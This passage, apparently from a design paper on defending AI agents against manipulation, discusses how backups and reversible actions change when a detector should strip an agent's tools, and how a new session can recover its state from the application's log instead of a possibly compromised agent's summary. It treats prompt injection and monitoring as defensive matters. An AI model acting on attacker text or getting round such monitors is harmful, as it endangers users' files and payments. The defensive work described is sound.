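Being able to undo an action reduces $H$, which changes when the tool should be removed. If deleting a shared folder would do 100 units of harm without a backup and 5 with one, the backup lets the agent keep its deletion tool after the first alarm in the earlier example. An operator worried about lost work may benefit more from adding backups or a delay before payments than from tuning the detector.

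A new session also needs a record of the actions completed in the old one, or the agent may pay the same invoice twice. The application can supply this from its own log of executed calls, which is more reliable than a summary by an agent that may have been manipulated. But logged arguments can contain the attacker's text, so the new agent should receive only fields such as the tool, time and amount. A person should also check the calls made between the first suspect text and the alarm. In the earlier PRISM example, they should separately check any message sent in the five minutes before the agent lost its sending tool, however the agent later gets the tool back.
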